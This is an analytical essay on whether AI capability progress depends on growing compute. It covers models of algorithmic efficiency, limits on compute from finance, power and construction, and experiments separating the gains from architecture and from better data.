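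### An early forecast of a turn to efficiency

In *AI and Compute* (2022), CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, forecast that the growth of training compute would soon slow. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that made deep learning popular in 2012. CSET argued that this growth could not continue because training cost too much, AI chips were in short supply, and very large models caused congestion in the data moving between processors. It expected developers to respond partly by improving algorithms and hardware, and by building systems for particular applications, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on compute.

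CSET was right that the old rate would not last. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every three to four months, or grew 8- to 16-fold a year. *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a forum post from about 2023, says that trend ended almost as soon as the researchers published their estimate. Six years after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, the largest models had used only about ten times its compute.

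The slowdown was much milder than CSET's argument implied, however. Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth since 2020 is slower than the OpenAI trend but still doubles compute every 5.2 months. Developers kept scaling up even as the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year. Methods improved as CSET had hoped, but developers used them on top of more compute, and general language models drew far more investment than specialized systems like AlphaFold. Because the expected field-wide shortage never came, this period did little to test whether scarcity pushes developers toward efficiency. Better evidence has to come from developers who were short of chips, such as DeepSeek.

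## The view that efficiency gains themselves need growing compute

Developers short of chips may want to do more efficiency research, but they need chips to do it. Researchers test a new method by training models with it, and results from small models can be misleading. Epoch AI suggests that two techniques, training on people's ratings of a model's answers and training a model to reason before it answers, would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Both probably matter a great deal at the scale of GPT-4. On this view, slower compute growth also slows the research meant to make up for it.

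Experiments already take most of the compute that developers spend on research and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A developer with that split would have only 11% more compute for experiments if it gave up its final runs altogether.

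### From compute to methods to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this view into a model. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The horizon Y depends on effective compute:

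Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F converts effective compute into a horizon. A second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

Here E is experiment compute (not the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla law), and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is smaller, some of the extra experiments are wasted. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b were 0, a fixed amount of experiment compute would improve methods by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, that compute adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. Economists have used this equation since the 1990s to describe research in general, usually with researchers as the input.

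Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to E^λ / A^b. If experiment compute grows quickly, methods improve faster, but ideas get harder to find as A rises, until the two effects balance. In the long run, A grows at λ/b times the growth rate of E. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates from OpenAI's spending and staff numbers that λ/b is about 0.95, which would mean that methods improve almost as fast as experiment compute grows.

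Whitfill and colleagues note that horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this can only happen if F is a power law. They estimate its exponent at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If training and experiment compute grow together, the horizon grows at 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.89 times the rate of compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches the trend METR measured up to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, to about 1.9-fold a year, the horizon takes 14 months to double.

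When compute growth slows, each efficiency improvement saves a longer wait for compute, but improvements also become rarer. In this model, the two effects cancel in the long run, so a year of research saves λ/b (about 0.95) years of waiting at any rate of compute growth. But just after compute growth halves, methods still improve at the old rate, so a year of research saves about two years of waiting. If λ and b are both 1 and methods were improving threefold a year before the slowdown, that figure falls to about 1.1 years within three years. A slowdown would therefore make efficiency research save more waiting time, as the previous view predicts, but only temporarily.

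### When experiment compute stops growing

If E is fixed, the second equation becomes dA/dt = k × A^(1−b), where k is a constant. Multiplying both sides by b × A^(b−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^b and the right side into the constant b × k. So A^b rises in a straight line. If A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is g, then

A(t) = (1 + b × g × t)^(1/b)

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) integrates the same equation and gets a more general form of the same result, in which A^b grows with the total research done. With fixed compute, methods keep improving without limit, but as a power of time instead of exponentially.

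Suppose methods are improving threefold a year when compute stops growing, so g is ln 3, or 1.10. If b is 1, then after five years A is 1 + 1.10 × 5, or about 6.5. At the old rate it would have been 3⁵, or 243. The first doubling takes 11 months, the second 22 and the third 44. The table shows the improvement in methods for other values of b.

| b | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Each doubling takes |
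|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas get no harder) | 3× | 243× | 59,049× | as long as the last |
| 0.25 | 2.6× | 32× | 197× | 1.2 times as long |
| 0.5 | 2.4× | 14× | 42× | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2.1× | 6.5× | 12× | twice as long |
| 2 | 1.8× | 3.5× | 4.8× | 4 times as long |

The first year is similar in every row, so a freeze would do little visible harm at first. By year five the value of b matters a great deal, but it can't be inferred from past growth, because steady growth determines only the ratio λ/b. A ratio of 0.95 fits both λ = 1 with b = 1.05, which gives about a sixfold gain in five years, and λ = 0.5 with b = 0.53, which gives about a thirteenfold gain. The last row is probably too pessimistic, since at this ratio λ would have to be 1.9, meaning that doubling the experiments almost quadruples progress.

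A faster initial rate of progress makes little difference. Epoch AI's best guess is that training methods, including better data, now improve about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If b is 1, five years without compute growth would bring a 12.5-fold improvement from that starting rate, instead of the 100,000-fold improvement if the rate continued.

A freeze also stops training compute from growing. The next table shows the position after five years, assuming that λ and b are both 1, compute and methods have each been tripling every year, and the horizon starts at one hour.

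| Growth of compute | Training compute | Methods | Effective compute | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 3× a year | 243× | 243× | 59,049× | 147 hours |
| Growth rate halves (1.7× a year) | 16× | 30× | 470× | 16 hours |
| Stops | 1× | 6.5× | 6.5× | 2.3 hours |

These figures apply better to a limit on the whole field than to a limit on one developer, because the equation has no term for copying. The earlier example of a laboratory cut off from new chips assumed that its methods kept improving threefold a year, or ninefold in two years. If the laboratory had to find every improvement itself, with b equal to 1, its methods would improve only 3.2-fold over the same period. But it can also read about methods that its rivals found with their growing stock of chips.

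### A test on two families of models

Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction of their model. If F is a power law, then among AI models built by the same methods, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every set of methods. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each include several sizes of model trained in much the same way. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

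Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906). The trend flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained the small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law, which raised the R² to 0.949.

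The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't regard it as decisive, since it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. More seriously, the test covers only F, the link between effective compute and capability. It holds methods fixed, so it cannot show whether experiment compute drives their improvement, the claim that distinguishes this view from the other two. The historical trends don't show this either. OpenAI's compute and staff both grew exponentially without a long pause between 2018 and 2025, so either would appear proportional to the horizon.

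### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Whitfill and colleagues illustrated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For a system that completes such tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years, because the higher reliability takes longer to reach and more of the progress falls in the slow years. The remaining flattening in the data could also lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for it, the delay for a system that completes week-long tasks half the time rose from two years to seven.

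These dates are now outdated because they were based on horizons doubling every seven months, and horizons have grown faster than that. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper, compared with the 2.4-fold growth that a seven-month doubling would have given. Tadepalli uses a later METR estimate, in which horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

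A doubling every 131 days is also hard to explain with this mechanism, because under the estimates above it would require compute to grow about ninefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and even the training compute of frontier models has grown only about fivefold a year. Either the estimated exponents are too low, or something besides compute has been speeding up progress.

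### Researchers and automated researchers

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers' labor out of their main model, partly because they find it plausible that compute is the real bottleneck and partly to simplify the mathematics. In an appendix they add labor and find that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. That calculation gives labor two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third, which reverses the weights in its source, Ho and Whitfill. With the weights corrected, the reduction is about 47%, so adding labor barely changes the result.

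It matters more under a freeze. If a developer's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as the appendix supposes, its methods would eventually improve by about 16% a year with the corrected weights, instead of slowing toward zero. That is still very slow compared with threefold. The calculation also assumes that labor can partly replace experiments, which is uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two analyses of the same data.

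AI systems might supply much more labor than people can, but the model rules out by assumption a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement speeds up the next without any new chips. Tadepalli makes almost the opposite assumption. He uses the same equation for progress, but counts only the work of people and AI systems as research input, leaving out the compute needed for experiments and training. With chips and human staff held fixed, progress accelerates by itself in 49% of his simulations. He cautions that the data are too poor to treat this figure as a probability. The two papers differ mainly in which input can run short, so we can't use either to determine whether experiment compute is the real limit.

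Cunningham and colleagues allow for both inputs. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from Anthropic's engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is too high, though the figure is probably rising. At 9%, help from AI would only partly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so progress would still slow down. In the frozen-compute example with b equal to 1, the five-year improvement would be roughly 17-fold, compared with 6.5-fold without AI labor.

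### Progress without much more training compute

Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data is a more likely explanation than methods whose gains grow with scale. Under the model of Whitfill and colleagues, horizons would grow about half as fast if training compute alone stopped growing, but they actually grew faster than before.

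Defenders of the model can answer that methods depend on experiment compute rather than training compute, and that experiment compute can keep growing while the largest training run stays the same size. Published figures may also leave out much of the training compute, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after the main run, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data on that stage to establish a trend. Gains from better data can also depend on uncounted compute. The usual accounting for distillation, for example, leaves out the compute that went into the larger model.

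These replies are plausible, but they make the model hard to test with public figures, because almost any gain could come from compute that nobody outside the company has counted. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. This supports both sides. More compute is going into research, as the model requires, but OpenAI is using it to do work that researchers would otherwise do, which the model leaves out.

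Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, which would give researchers compute budgets at random and compare how much each group improves its methods. If the groups with small budgets did nearly as well, a freeze would do much less harm than the equation predicts. But checking whether their methods work at the frontier could take a frontier-sized training run, which few organizations can afford.

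## What could slow the growth of compute, and when

The three views disagree about what would follow a slowdown in compute growth, but by late 2026 there was little sign of one. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, when demand for chips surged after the release of ChatGPT. There are hints that growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

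### The parts of compute growth

The compute in a training run is the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the length of the run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these three factors for the largest models since 2018.

| Part | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
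| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The parts multiply to less than the total because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for some models.

The compute available to developers depends on spending and on performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the recent rate given earlier, they can add about 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the measured growth.

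Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, and they are the part closest to a limit. Suppose a run must finish by a fixed date. An earlier start gives it more time but commits it to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L has effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. If methods improve threefold a year and chip price-performance improves 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI arrives at the same length. It finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and projects that they will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

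The limit on the length of training runs applies to every developer. It slows the growth of training compute but doesn't cap the amount. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. When they reach the limit depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If training methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent guess, the best run length is under five months, and some developers may have passed it already.

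### Revenue and finance

Five companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) pay for much of the new capacity, and their spending is growing faster than the cash their operations bring in. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports Epoch AI's estimate that this operating cash flow grows about 23% a year and that spending would overtake it around the third quarter of 2026. Analysts' forecasts of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion over 12 months, from about $26 billion a year earlier. The companies are now raising money from outside, including $85 billion from Alphabet's sale of shares. FactSet (2026) also describes a growing use of debt and large leases.

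If investors refused to provide more money, the five companies could still spend what they earn. Their spending would then grow by 23% a year instead of 70%, and new capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Oracle would probably be affected first, since it lacks the large cash reserves of the other four.

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of the year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand. But The Information considers capital the main bottleneck now, and cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that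 a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Its article introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips and need to raise such sums.

Financing may limit compute growth more tightly later in the decade. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the world's total because they used only 15 to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's total tripled each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's total. To sustain fourfold growth, capital spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030.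 Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Epoch AI acknowledges that these estimates are tentative, but they fit OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows more slowly after 2028. Growth would slow rather than stop, because the stock of chips would keep rising for years even if spending stayed flat.

### Power, chips and construction time

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) put energy at only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing frontier models, so a developer would pay far more than the usual price for power before it left expensive chips idle. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, xAI used mobile generators at its Colossus data center because the local grid had too little capacity.

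Power supply has not yet stopped the largest sites from growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that new chips deliver about 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year. If sites could get no more power, their owners could still increase compute at roughly that rate by replacing old chips.

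Planned sites suggest that the largest AI data centers will grow more slowly. Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. In its June 2026 projection, Colossus 2 reaches 1.1 million in July 2026, and no site is larger until Google's Goodnight reaches 2 million in October 2027. Meta's Hyperion would follow with 3.7 million in January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would double about every ten months instead of every seven. However, Epoch AI's data cover only about 44% of the world's AI compute and may miss some projects. Several other sites are due to reach around 1 million in the meantime, so total capacity can keep rising even when the largest site isn't growing.

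Larger expansions of compute take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data center takes one to two years, a major upgrade to a chip factory about two, and a new advanced factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute therefore adds about a year to the time between the decision to invest and the finished product. Investors want to see what one expansion earns before they fund the next, so longer projects slow growth. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With the added delays, Epoch AI expects it to reach that value around 2035.

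Growth has not yet slowed as this forecast suggests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Construction can also be quick, as when xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days. But the longest delays are still to come, because a developer would need entirely new factories only once its investment reached about $300 billion.

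Chips were already scarce in 2026, and the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Supply can still jump. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the Google-designed chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100 equivalents. It also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. A shortage of memory chips could therefore make it harder to serve users even while total FLOP per second kept rising.

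### Law and voluntary pauses

A law could cap compute, but existing laws are mostly less restrictive. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold but doesn't forbid those runs, and US export rules restrict only some countries. If a law capped only the size of training runs, developers could still buy chips for experiments and for serving users. A cap on the number of chips would limit those uses as well as training.

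OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026 because of safety concerns. Such a pause applies only to the developer that chooses it, and new chips keep arriving while it lasts. A laboratory whose capacity grows fourfold a year has 1.4 times as much after a three-month pause, so its next run can be larger than the one it put off. A pause would slow the growth of compute only if it lasted long enough for the developer or its investors to cancel orders. If the pause also covered experiments, it could delay the discovery of better methods.

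### Why the largest training run can shrink while total compute grows

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training, the stage after the long main training run on text (pre-training). Most developers had spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train models to reason, which made extra post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that developers could then reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model trained the new way with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one trained the old way with $200 million and $2 million.

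OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But larger models take more time and compute to experiment on, OpenAI probably lacked enough suitable training data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI also had too few chips for a much larger run. A run that continued the pattern of earlier GPT models would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, thought it would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

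OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. OpenAI chose a smaller final training run for GPT-5 while its compute supply was growing, so that run provides little evidence of how a laboratory would fare with a fixed supply.

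Epoch AI expected the savings to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and further increases would then require a much larger total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and You's forecast did not include a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. These predictions are hard to check because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

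### Whether more compute will keep paying for itself

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow even if developers keep getting more chips. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argued that reinforcement learning, the method behind the new post-training, makes poor use of extra compute, and that most of its gains come from letting models think for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion in February 2026, he expected only a little slowing that year because he thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that. He predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

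Another participant quotes OpenAI's argument that growth can continue because better models attract more users, whose payments fund the next round of compute. The disagreement depends largely on whether a model's value rises as fast as its cost. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that ten times the effective compute lets a model do tasks only 2.8 times as long. If a model's value rose in proportion to task length, revenue would fall behind costs unless cheaper chips and better methods supplied most of the increase in effective compute. The jump in Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 suggests that value can rise much faster than task length, at least for a time.

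A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, replies to Ord without assuming that AI investment will outgrow the economy. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute still grows tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that methods keep improving at their old pace after compute growth slows, which the third view denies. If methods eventually improve almost as fast as experiment compute grows, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the same tenfold increase would take about 3.5 years.

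### Signs of a slowdown in 2027 and 2028

Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by July 2026, so its next few reports will help show whether the recent signs of slower growth reflected only a lull. If new capacity grew less than about 1.8-fold a year for several quarters after Rubin arrived, the big buyers would probably have stopped spending beyond their cash flow. Growth in their spending plans closer to 23% a year than 70% would suggest the same. Rising rental prices during a slowdown would suggest a shortage of chips or power, while falling prices would suggest weak demand.

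OpenAI expects its data centers to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Reaching 12 would mean its power grew 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before. A total far below 12 would indicate a slowdown at a leading laboratory. Long delays at the Goodnight or Hyperion data centers would suggest trouble with construction or power. If nobody has completed a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027, that would be weaker evidence of a slowdown, because developers might have found a better use for their chips, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

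## How much efficiency gain remains when compute is held fixed

Several of the earlier examples assumed that methods would keep improving about threefold a year. Researchers estimated that rate while compute was growing at least as fast, and part of the gain may have come from that growth, because some methods save little compute on a small training run but a lot on a large one. Researchers can check this by training models with old and new methods on the same compute budget and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

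### The usual estimate

The threefold figure comes mainly from Ho and colleagues, who collected results from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. In their preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with newer data and got 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. At the bottom of that range, nine years of progress would multiply efficiency by about 38, compared with the 22,000 usually quoted.

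The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this could bias the result. A developer with unusually good methods might train on less data because it can still lead. The fit would then underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill estimates that the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, which would reduce the yearly gain from threefold to 1.13-fold and the total from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

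Whitfill doesn't put much weight on this number. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and the bias could also be in the other direction. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the fit underestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on how data and methods were correlated.

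These data also can't show whether the gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted the performance of models left out of the fit almost as well as their preferred version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from benchmark scores but had too few starting models at different levels of compute to test whether gains depend on scale.

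### Parallel and diverging curves

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a given loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the loss above E falls along a roughly straight line as compute rises. Suppose the old method's line is aC^−α and the new method's is bC^−β. Then

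f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the lines are parallel and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the new method's line is steeper and the gain grows with compute. The table compares a method that always cuts the compute needed by a factor of three with one that cuts it by a factor of two at 10¹⁸ FLOP and has a steeper line (α/β = 0.75).

| Compute with the old method | Gain with parallel lines | Gain with diverging lines |
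|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3× | 2× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3× | 6.3× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3× | 20× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3× | 63× |

At 10¹⁸ FLOP the first method looks better. A laboratory that stays at that scale only ever gets a twofold gain from the second method. For another laboratory that moves from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, the gain from the second method rises from twofold to twentyfold. An observer who compares that laboratory's models with the old method will record a tenfold improvement in methods over that time, although nobody has discovered anything new.

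### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues looked for both kinds of gain in the history of language models. In a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older version (an ablation). Newer ways of normalizing the signals inside the network reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 1.87, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) by 1.17. The schedule for lowering the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

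These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of the changes gives a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four together, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They suggest that an old part works less well in a modern network than it did with the parts it was designed for, much as a Model T engine would in a modern car. Combining the gains claimed in separate papers will therefore tend to exaggerate progress.

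Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers for changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture of experts (networks that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the 7.9, these imply that more than a decade of research reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 76 at this very small scale.

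Experiments on how the gain changes with scale used transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Most of the difference therefore came with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

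Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a 2023 model. There the switch to the transformer saves a factor of 352, the Chinchilla balance between parameters and data saves 3.7, and everything else saves 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla balance, whose gains both grow with scale, supply 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. (Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7 with the Chinchilla law's original constants. The corrected ones give about 2.4.)

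Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, or about a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale. Their formula let the transformer's advantage vary only slightly with scale, so they may have counted the rest of that advantage as steady progress by the whole field.

Gundlach and colleagues say their total comes within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate. This understates the gap, because their total covers the 11 years from 2012 and the 22,000-fold estimate covers only nine. If the compute required halved every eight months for 11 years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, so the unexplained factor is closer to 28.

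The extrapolation is a bigger problem, because the lines extend nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest transformer in the scaling experiments, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the lines still passed through the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP but the gap between their exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI adds that scale dependence may itself change with scale. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, an old chip.

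The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. With more tuning, the LSTM's line might have been steeper. I think the direction of their result is more certain than its size, since the advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range they measured.

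### Progress depends on the baseline

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using more compute each time but the same method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers.

Both results follow from the slopes. In their calculation, the mixture-of-experts model needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer at every scale, so the gain stays at twofold throughout. The LSTM's line falls more slowly, so matching a larger transformer would take a disproportionately larger LSTM. With the exponents above, compute growth of about 3.5-fold a year is enough to produce the whole 63%.

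A forecaster who measures progress against an old method may therefore find a steady exponential trend and wrongly expect it to continue after compute stops growing. When the developer's compute stops growing, so does its advantage over the LSTM. The developer keeps its existing gains, but further gains must come from new methods or better data.

### Better data

A large part of what people call algorithmic progress may come from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency between them. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data made much of the difference. Developers once trained on uncurated web pages, and now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models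 to do well. They also pay for data, as the data company Surge AI's revenue of over $1 billion suggests.

Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which mattered more. Patel and Han published such an experiment in September 2026. Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer datasets may matter more than they had assumed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained combinations of them with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection of text selected for usefulness with a trained classifier.

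At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, or 1.51-fold a year, and six years of better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a reduction of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, a third of what multiplying the separate gains would give. As in the ablations, combining separate estimates overstates the real improvement.

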